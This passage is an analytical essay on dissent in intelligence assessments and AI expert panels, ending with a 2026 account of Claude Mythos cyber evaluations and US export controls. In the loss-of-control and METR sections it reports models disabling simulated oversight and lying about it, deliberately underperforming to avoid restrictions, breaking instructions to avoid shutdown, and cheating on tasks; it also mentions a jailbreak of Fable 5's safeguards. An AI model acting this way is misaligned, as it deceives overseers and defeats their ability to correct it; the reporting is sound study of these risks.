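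The other explanation is that an analyst who contradicts her superiors risks her reputation and perhaps her promotion, so she is unlikely to do it without a reason. An appointed critic, however, is assigned to object and would have done so anyway.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an attack is being prepared. Every month, the devil's advocate writes a paper predicting an attack, whatever the evidence. This month's paper should therefore not change the official's estimate unless it contains a new fact or a good argument. Now suppose an ordinary analyst would send a warning in 60 per cent of the cases in which an attack was coming and in 5 per cent of the others. Her warning is twelve times as likely if an attack is coming, so it should raise the official's estimate from 5 to about 39 per cent even before he reads her reasons.

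A dissenter who speaks up at personal risk shows that she is sincere, but she may still be wrong. The Air Force general who interrupted Eisenhower's briefing also took a risk, and no one outside Air Force intelligence agreed with him. People with fixed ideas may suffer for them again and again. In the calculation, the analyst's warning carries so much weight because she rarely gives false alarms, which a reader can know only if someone has kept count.

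The Israeli case also doesn't fit neatly into either category. By his own account, the head of the review department believed what he wrote in September 2023. But his readers expected a contrary paper from him, so they had no easy way to tell a warning from an exercise. He could have helped them by stating his own probability estimate and whether it had changed since the spring.

### Can an appointed critic protect sincere ones?

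Defenders of such units reply that comparing the two kinds of critic overlooks how the appointed one makes it safer for others to speak. The motto of the book on the Israeli department is "Without an institution of supervision, there is no culture of supervision." An analyst who would never be the first to contradict a general might do so after the appointed critic has.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s support this. He asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length, after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer on his instructions. They went along with the group in about 37 per cent of their answers. If one other person answered correctly, they made only about a quarter as many mistakes. Breaking the unanimity helped even when the dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's, with errors falling to 9 per cent. But Asch's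 subjects did not know that the dissenter was playing a part, whereas people in an agency know that a devil's advocate has been assigned the role.

There is little sign of such protection in Israel before the attack. The review department had existed for almost fifty years, yet a commander still threatened a soldier with a court-martial for her reports. The department may have been too small to protect her, since it had shrunk to almost nothing. It may also have been in the wrong place, since it reviewed the Research Division's papers while the warnings got no further than a division headquarters and Unit 8200. To protect sincere dissenters, a review department would have to look for them and pass on their evidence under its own name.

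### Structured analytic techniques

Agencies have also tried to build criticism into analysis through structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that force an analyst to consider alternatives. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and all the evidence, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The purpose is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

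The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how this can go wrong. An analyst in 2002 could have defended these marks:

| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, export-controlled alloy | consistent | consistent |
| Same dimensions as an existing Iraqi rocket | consistent, after machining | consistent |
| Unusually fine tolerances | consistent | inconsistent |

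The centrifuge hypothesis ranks first because no evidence is marked inconsistent with it. But the match with the rocket would be a remarkable coincidence if the tubes were for centrifuges. If the match is 50 times as likely under the rocket hypothesis, and the fine tolerances are 5 times as likely under the centrifuge hypothesis, the evidence favours rockets by 10 to 1. Marking evidence only as consistent or inconsistent discards these differences in likelihood.

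Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, had 24 people investigate an explosion on an American battleship. The technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among those with no experience as analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not. Those trained in it skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

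In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked analysts how likely it was that a person belonged to each of several fictional tribes, a question with a correct answer. Those who used the technique were better at telling which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues not trained in it. The researchers cut the average error by 61 per cent without changing how anyone reasoned. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts. The two studies share authors and probably participants, so they should not count as fully independent. In *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Martha Whitesmith of King's College London tested the version taught to British officials and found no significant effect on confirmation bias.

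The RAND Corporation's review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), was more favourable. It found that reports using such techniques "addressed a broader range of potential outcomes and implications" than others, as Hanauer and Connell quote it. This breadth is useful to a minister, but it doesn't show that the reports were more accurate, and it may exist because more thorough analysts choose to use the techniques. RAND noted that the agencies had not systematically checked whether the techniques worked, and it proposed controlled experiments.

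Hanauer and Connell argue that training in structured techniques would have given Israeli analysts a way to resist the prevailing assumption. The experiments give little reason to expect that a table of hypotheses would do this. Hanauer and Connell's suggestion of a war game is more promising. Israel had the Jericho Wall plan and could have played it through to test the claim that the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. A game can reveal facts, such as how few soldiers stood between the fence and the nearest village, and a senior officer would find a fact harder to dismiss than an argument.

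### From the laboratory to an agency

Many of the experiments on dissent used students who had never met, would not meet again, and talked for an hour or so about a matter in which none of them had a stake. Their dissenters risked very little, so the experiments can show what happens after a sincere dissenter speaks but not how often one will speak. Speaking up is riskier in an army, so sincere dissent will be rarer there than in a laboratory. This makes an appointed critic more valuable than the direct comparison with sincere dissenters suggests.

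A devil's advocate in an experiment plays the part once, but one in an agency plays it for years before the same readers, who learn that he is usually wrong. They could well discount his arguments more after a hundred memos than Nemeth's participants did after a single conversation, but no experiment has lasted long enough to check.

The study by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey applies to intelligence work better than most, because its participants were employees and managers and it examined which information groups ask for, which is close to what intelligence officers do. The work on competing hypotheses used real analysts, but on artificial problems with no enemy trying to deceive them. These tests also measured accuracy, whereas most research on dissent measured what people chose to read or how many ideas they had, and having more ideas doesn't ensure that a group chooses the right one.

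An assigned critic probably influences people less than a sincere one in a government agency too, because the experiments agree on this and the reasons for it apply at least as strongly there. The size of the difference in an agency is unknown. An agency could test the use of a devil's advocate fairly easily by assigning one to a random half of its draft assessments and comparing the forecasts in both halves with what happened. Over several years it would learn whether the critic improves the forecasts and build a record of his false alarms, which the readers of the Israeli department's memos lacked in September 2023.

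## The International AI Safety Report and the UN and EU panels

In November 2023, the countries at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park agreed to support a joint scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has chaired the project from the start. His team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and February 2026. Scientists who disagree with each other write one text together, and government nominees comment on it. Unlike Israeli military intelligence, the project has no appointed devil's advocate.

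### Who decides the wording

Under the principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair decides the report's scope, picks its writers and settles its content, including the final wording. He also appoints a group of senior advisers. The report may not recommend policies.

An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The nominees include academics and officials. For the January 2025 edition, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. A secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

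Under the rules, reports should say where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". If the panel can't agree after its meetings, the chair decides. Members who still disagree when they see the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This is close to the American procedure, in which the estimate belongs to the Director and an agency that disagrees gets a footnote. But American agencies have their own analysts, and the Energy Department could dissent on centrifuges because it employed centrifuge engineers. In Bengio's project, only the government nominees have a right to recorded dissent, not the writers and senior advisers, who include many of the leading researchers. A virologist on the writing team who thinks the chapter on biological weapons is too mild can argue with the chair or resign. If she stays,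 she is listed as a contributor, and many readers will assume that she agrees with the report, despite a disclaimer that it does not represent any individual's views.

These procedures covered only the interim report and the first full edition. The British government planned to review them before any later report.

### Ireland's objection

The interim report, which the UK government published as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, has a page headed "Differing views" after the conclusion and a note from the chair. The only person named on that page is Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who made two points.

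He thought the tone "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but he feared that the language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would lead policymakers to take less notice of the report. He also asked for future editions to assess AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people receive, and to cover the range of possible regulation. He called the lack of anything on human rights assessments a significant omission.

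Neither point contradicts a claim about what AI can do or how likely a harm is. A minister who read the page would not have learned which scientific findings were in doubt. Some clearly were, because the contributors had written three pages earlier that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about the capabilities of AI, its risks and the ways to reduce them.

These disagreements never reached the dissent page, partly because most of the people who held them had no right to use it, and partly because the report usually gives the range of expert opinion in its main text ("some experts think..."). Someone who finds her own view in that range has little reason to ask for a note, even if the text doesn't say how many people share the view or what they know.

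Bengio did not answer Seoighe, and his note, which comes just before the dissent page, doesn't mention the dissent. He wrote that a balanced discussion had been "especially important to me", and he named topics the next report should cover more fully, including the environment and unequal access to AI between countries, neither of which Seoighe had requested. Bengio also announced that he would invite evidence from companies, which he had kept out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest.

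### The next two editions

The contents list of the January 2025 edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), has no entry for differing views. The 96 contributors again said that they disagreed on questions minor and major. Seoighe was still on the panel. One passage addresses his first complaint, warning that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and insisting that the choices of societies and governments will determine what happens, but the text does not connect it with him.

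The project did the opposite of what he wanted on his second complaint. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and left human rights and fairness largely to other bodies such as the new UN panel.

That edition lists no differing views in its contents either. Perhaps no nominee asked for a note, but readers can't tell whether that is the reason or whether notes are no longer offered. The panel's role may also have shrunk. The contributors' page now states that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The January 2025 edition did not use this phrase, which first appeared in an October 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Nominees who have only given technical feedback have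 not endorsed anything, so they have less to dissent from, and readers can no longer infer their governments' views from their silence.

The most important correction to the January 2025 edition came from the chair, Bengio. The writers had finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a note added at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning "that many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently", and told readers to bear this in mind when they read the risk assessments.

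Bengio deserves credit for admitting the mistake in print. But if many experts thought the test was out of reach, some presumably did not, and readers can't tell from the report who they were. If one of the writers had predicted in the summer of 2024 that a model would pass the test by the end of the year, the report would have grouped her with those who thought progress could be "extremely rapid", with no name or date. Nobody could have looked up her prediction in January and decided to pay more attention to her next one.

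### Loss of control in successive texts

The experts disagree most sharply about loss of control, a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The wording on this subject changed considerably between May 2024 and July 2026, when the UN panel published its first report.

| Passage | What it tells the reader about expert opinion |
|---|---|
| May 2024, conclusion | No consensus on how likely this is or when it might happen |
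| January 2025, executive summary | Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest chance that deserves attention because of the stakes |
| February 2026, executive summary | No mention of a disagreement |
| February 2026, chapter | Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention |
| July 2026, UN executive summary | No mention of a disagreement |

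In 2026 the disagreement moved out of the executive summary and into a chapter that starts on page 76. Kent's dissenter had to leave his reasons inside the document too, but he kept a line at the front.

The chapter also reduces the three groups of experts in the January 2025 report to two, merging those who thought loss of control likely with those who saw a modest chance of it. Someone who puts the probability at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 70 per cent could both say that it is "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, so a reader can no longer tell that some experts think loss of control likely. The chapter adds that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, which is a weaker claim than calling it likely.

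But the 2026 chapter explains the disagreement much better than the earlier summary did. Bengio and colleagues trace it to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. They also give the sceptics' two main arguments, that AI will never have the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This is the "why" called for in the 2024 rules, and it lets readers check each argument against the evidence.

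The argument from monitoring is somewhat weaker than it was. The 2026 edition describes experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs. Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on a test of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at recognising tests. Monitoring that relies on tests will miss a danger if the model behaves differently outside them.

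The argument that AI will never have the abilities is harder to judge, because present-day results cannot settle it. In January 2025 there was broad consensus that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 reached the same conclusion. It noted, for example, that models could not yet pass the identity checks needed to rent computers on which to copy themselves. But it added that systems were improving in relevant areas.

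By July 2026, the executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) no longer offered this reassurance. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions was accumulating. In laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

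The two reports also differ on how fast AI abilities are growing. According to the February 2026 edition, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a human expert half an hour, with an 80 per cent success rate, and the length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months. The UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months. Going from half an hour to an eight-hour working day takes four doublings, or 28 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster. These tasks are well specified, so the figures probably overstate what the systems can do in an ordinary office. At these rates, task length grows by a factor of three to eight between annual editions, so a consensus about "current systems" is out of date within months.

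None of this shows that loss of control is likely, but it should have moved the estimates of people in the middle. Readers can't tell whether it did, because no edition gives probabilities for the risk. The 2026 edition does give them for whether AI progress might soon speed up so much that six years' worth takes only two. The median estimate was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among skilled general forecasters. A minister would learn more from two such estimates for loss of control, updated each year, than from the word "some".

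The passages on the pace of progress have a related fault. In January 2025 the writers said that progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The 2026 edition sets out four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to AI systems that match human remote workers. The writers call all four plausible and say that experts have little consensus on which is most likely. Like Team B's claim that a probability was "not zero", these passages are compatible with almost anything that might happen, though they may be an honest account of a divided field.

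### The American absence

The February 2026 edition lists China, the United Kingdom and the European Union among those that nominated panel members, but not the United States. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, but Bengio confirmed that their government declined to back the final version.

The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why. The administration may have objected to something in the text. Or it may not have objected to the science, and may have been acting as part of a general withdrawal from international commitments. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

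An unexplained absence is about the least informative kind of dissent. Anyone who reads Seoighe's note can decide whether the report is too gloomy and give it less weight if so. Nobody can assess the American position this way, although the United States' objections would be the most worth knowing. According to the United Nations, the country has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If American officials thought a chapter was wrong because of something they had learned from a developer, even a three-line footnote explaining this would have helped.

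### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel produces one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and does not cover military uses of AI. The resolution has no rules on voting or on what a dissenting member may do.

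This was partly a political choice. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That left the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write its rules of procedure. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, all the member states meet to decide the rules.

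In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that would review the annual report, add footnotes recording dissenting opinions and, if it could not reach consensus, approve the text by a two-thirds majority. Here too, the footnotes would have come from the reviewers, not from the separate expert committee that drafted the report. The General Assembly did not set up such a council.

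More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The UN Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", so governments can't edit its conclusions line by line as they do with the IPCC's summary. The American government still objected. One of its officials said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Two Americans sit on the panel in a personal capacity.

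The panel published its preliminary report four months after that first meeting. The members describe their mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", which goes further than the resolution, which does not mention "disagreements". But in the executive summary they name no question on which experts are divided. They acknowledge dissent mainly in a disclaimer, where they write that the report represents a broad consensus, that nobody is expected to endorse every point, and that their agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous. Readers can infer that at least one member rejects at least one statement, but not which member or statement.

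Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made this complaint within days. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the value of such a panel lies in showing where. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the group is hardly hostile to the project.

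The researchers also asked why the report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. They pointed out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Seoighe had made a similar criticism of Bengio's other report two years earlier.

At least five of the UN panel's 40 members worked on the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. A minister who finds the same conclusion in both the panel's report and the Safety Report should therefore not count it as two independent judgments, just as she should not simply count how many agencies took each side in the dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

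### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Unlike the other two bodies, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must state the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission may then use its legal powers to investigate, for example by demanding documents from the developer. A vote among these experts can therefore lead directly to government action, which is the fourth sense of "weight".

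Voting rules matter more for the EU panel than for a body that only writes reports. The implementing regulation, the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), leaves much of the detail to the panel, which adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority and in agreement with its secretariat. Those rules must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. Article 8 lists what the rules must contain, and although the list is not exhaustive, it does not include letting a minority attach its reasons to a decision. While the regulation was still a draft, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended that a simple majority be enough to issue an alert.

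A silence procedure is quick, which is useful if a dangerous model is already on sale. But it counts as supporters any members who were too busy to read the draft, and anyone who objects has to give their name and stop the process.

A majority rule also treats a minority that opposes an alert differently from a minority that wants one. If most members want an alert and a few think it unfounded, the AI Office receives the alert and can consult others before it acts. But suppose seven of the panel's nine virologists think a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and the other members, who mostly know about software or law, are not persuaded. The vote fails, no alert is sent, and unless the rules provide for reporting dissent, the AI Office may never learn that the members who know most about viruses were worried.

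One remedy would be to let a small group issue an alert. But the AI Office would get more false alarms and would soon take alerts less seriously, as happens with a devil's advocate who objects every month. It would burden the Office less to forward every failed proposal for an alert, with the vote and both sides' reasons. The Office would not have to act, but it could see, for instance, that the minority were virologists.

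### Consensus wording and informed outliers

The best argument for consensus wording is that it makes a report hard for governments to dismiss. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls expert consensus "a critical component of international cooperation" on new technologies. Nominees of the Chinese and American governments reviewed the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so neither government could easily reject a sentence in it as the other's propaganda.

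Agreement between people who usually disagree is also good evidence. In January 2025 some contributors thought that AI would probably escape human control and others thought the idea absurd. Both groups accepted that the systems of the time could not do it, and a minister could rely on that shared view more than on the views of either group alone. Unlimited footnotes would also cause problems, because government nominees hold the right to write them. A government with a large AI industry could object to every inconvenient finding, and readers would have to guess which objections were scientific.

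This defence works for sentences on which the experts agree, but not for those that cite "some experts". That phrase could mean two people or two hundred, and they could be researchers who have spent years testing models for deception or eminent people from another field. In the dispute over Iraq's tubes, the most useful thing a reader could know was that the dissenters built centrifuges. When a report omits who holds a view, readers can't tell whether the dissenters are specialists, even if it describes their opinion fairly.

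It isn't obvious whether the hidden outliers are mostly optimistic or alarmed. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so the worried side has influence over the text. Yann LeCun, who is about as distinguished in the field as Bengio and dismisses such fears, does not appear among the contributors to either full edition. A critic who shares Seoighe's view could reasonably suspect that consensus wording has muted the optimists, while an alarmed researcher grouped with people at 2 per cent could suspect that it has muted researchers like her.

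The project could keep its common text and still record dissent by giving every contributor the right that its 2024 rules gave to government nominees. A contributor who rejects a finding would get a few lines in an appendix to identify it, give their own probability and say what evidence would change their mind. Some would raise the same objection in every edition, but their names and probabilities would be on record, and readers could check how accurate they had been. The appendix might add five or ten pages to a report of more than 150, not counting references.

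## Claude Mythos, 2026: test results, sceptics and an export order

The experts on the international panels wrote about AI models in general and had no power over any of them. In June 2026 an order from the American government led a company to switch off two models for all its customers. The government based the order on a technical judgment that it did not publish and that many security specialists rejected.

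Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It offered the model only to a limited group of technology and security firms because it thought the model could do great damage in the wrong hands. On 9 June it released two successors, Mythos 5, which again went only to vetted partners, and Fable 5, which was open to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block dangerous requests.

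### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. But each task tests one skill in isolation, and a real attack requires many skills in the right order.

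AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, which means it averaged about 18 in the seven that failed. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

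AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, as the institute reported in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. If nine completions fell at random among twenty attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That network includes industrial control systems, and no model had solved it before. The two results together make a real improvement more likely than either does alone.

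The institute concluded from the April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked much of the protective software that companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

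### From eight months to under five

AISI also tracks how fast these abilities are growing. It rates a set of self-contained cybersecurity tasks by how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

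AISI wrote that it was too early to tell whether the two results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend, and it did not announce a third rate. It had good reason for caution, because the models got nearly full marks, and the test can't show how far their ability extends beyond its hardest task. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

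The earlier revision had stronger evidence behind it. When AISI removed any single model from the pre-Mythos data, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute revised its estimate when it had enough evidence and stated its doubt when it did not. Few of the intelligence assessments in the earlier cases separated those two steps so clearly.

### What a capability evaluation can settle

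A success in a test is usually stronger evidence than a failure. After April, nobody could reasonably deny that AI models could carry out a 32-step attack on an undefended network. A failure may mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not draw it out. When Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI pointed out that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, and the newer version completed the test within weeks.

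Drawing out an ability can also take a lot of computing. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the best models were still improving at that limit. On the shorter tasks it allowed 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. An expert who thinks a model is more dangerous than its scores suggest can therefore propose a specific change for the assessor to test, such as a larger token budget or better software tools for the model.

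Success in a simulation also may not carry over to a defended system. Suppose defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and expelling the intruder at each of the 32 steps. A model that finishes six attempts in ten on the undefended network would then finish only about one in ten. That rate might reassure the head of security at a single bank, but it would not reassure a government if attackers could try a hundred companies at little expense, because they would still take over about a dozen. The test measures the success rate on the undefended network. AISI's readers have to guess the chance of detection, and the government has to decide whether it is worried about an attack on one company or on many.

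Even scoring a test can require judgment. In June 2026, METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work, published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed a task in a way the designers would not accept, for instance by finding the answers. METR did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a full day, succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure.

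| How the cheating attempts count | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| as failures | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| left out | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| as successes | 7 of 10 | 70% |

METR's best-known time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A day's work is beyond this model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two scoring rules.

The right way to score cheating depends on the question being asked. A company that wants to know whether it can hand the model a day's work should count cheating as failure, because it would have to throw the work away. An official who worries about models evading controls would learn more from the three cheating attempts than from the four honest successes. Excluding the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done about as well in them as in the rest, which is doubtful if it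 cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. Two experts who agree about what happened in every attempt could still give a minister very different figures, and an assessment that recorded only those figures would make a disagreement about scoring look like one about the model.

### What Senator Warner was told

AISI had left open whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. On 11 June Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing of the Senate's banking committee that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Warner made the claim while arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release.

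Later reporting made the claim less dramatic. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cited an anonymous official who said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together. The official said that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, which relied on other press reports, also described an exercise by the government's own testers, with no outside intrusion.

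The quotation had spread after Shashank Joshi used it in an *Economist* article. Some readers took it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Joshi then wrote that reading the sentence literally would be a mistake, since the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats. The NSA declined to comment.

The public therefore has a senator's account of a general's remark and a milder version from an unnamed official. Neither account makes clear whether the model started inside or outside the networks, whether defenders were trying to stop it, how much help it had from people, or which version of Mythos the agencies used. If it started outside and defenders were on duty, the exercise went far beyond anything AISI had reported. If the testers placed it inside and told the defenders not to intervene, the exercise may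 have shown little more than AISI's simulation did, though on real systems. The government could describe the test conditions without revealing the weaknesses, which it has good reason to keep secret.

Specialists who doubted the claim were in roughly the same position as Brian Jones, who could not answer a report he had never seen. They could examine and dispute AISI's figures, but they could only decide whether to trust what Rudd was supposed to have said.

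### Was Mythos ahead of the trend?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, argued that Mythos was close to the trend set by earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, took a similar position in its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, although it shares little of Marcus's general outlook. Its witness said that the cyber abilities of current models followed a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump, but also called the risks to security and critical infrastructure credible.

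The measurements support this view for software in general but not for cybersecurity. According to AISI, METR's results imply that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4 months. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, Mythos Preview was well above the trend.

The "near trend" result is evidence that Mythos was not a sudden break with the past, but it doesn't show that the model is harmless. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model with twice the horizon the trend predicts has arrived 4.7 months early. Someone who had planned for the trend would still have faced an equally capable model by the autumn.

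In June, after the government had restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models, more than 100 security specialists, including leaders from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, wrote an open letter. They said the models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". Many of the specialists regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same kind of work.

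AISI's results partly support the sceptics. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the April version of Mythos Preview. At the time of its comparison, AISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) for cybersecurity, but put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. It roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. A specialist can use such a model for daily security work even if it doesn't match Mythos. Still, a restriction that keeps a model from foreign attackers loses much of its value if they can download an equally good one half a year later.

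### Eighteen days in June

On 11 June, two days after the public release of Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration that Fable's safeguards could fail. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that officials asked the NSA to help review the matter, and that the agency said it believed the safeguards could be stripped away.

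Senior officials spent much of the next day on the phone with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wanted him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and he asked for more time and information, according to POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

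The two sides disagree even about what happened that afternoon. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the order was a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat.

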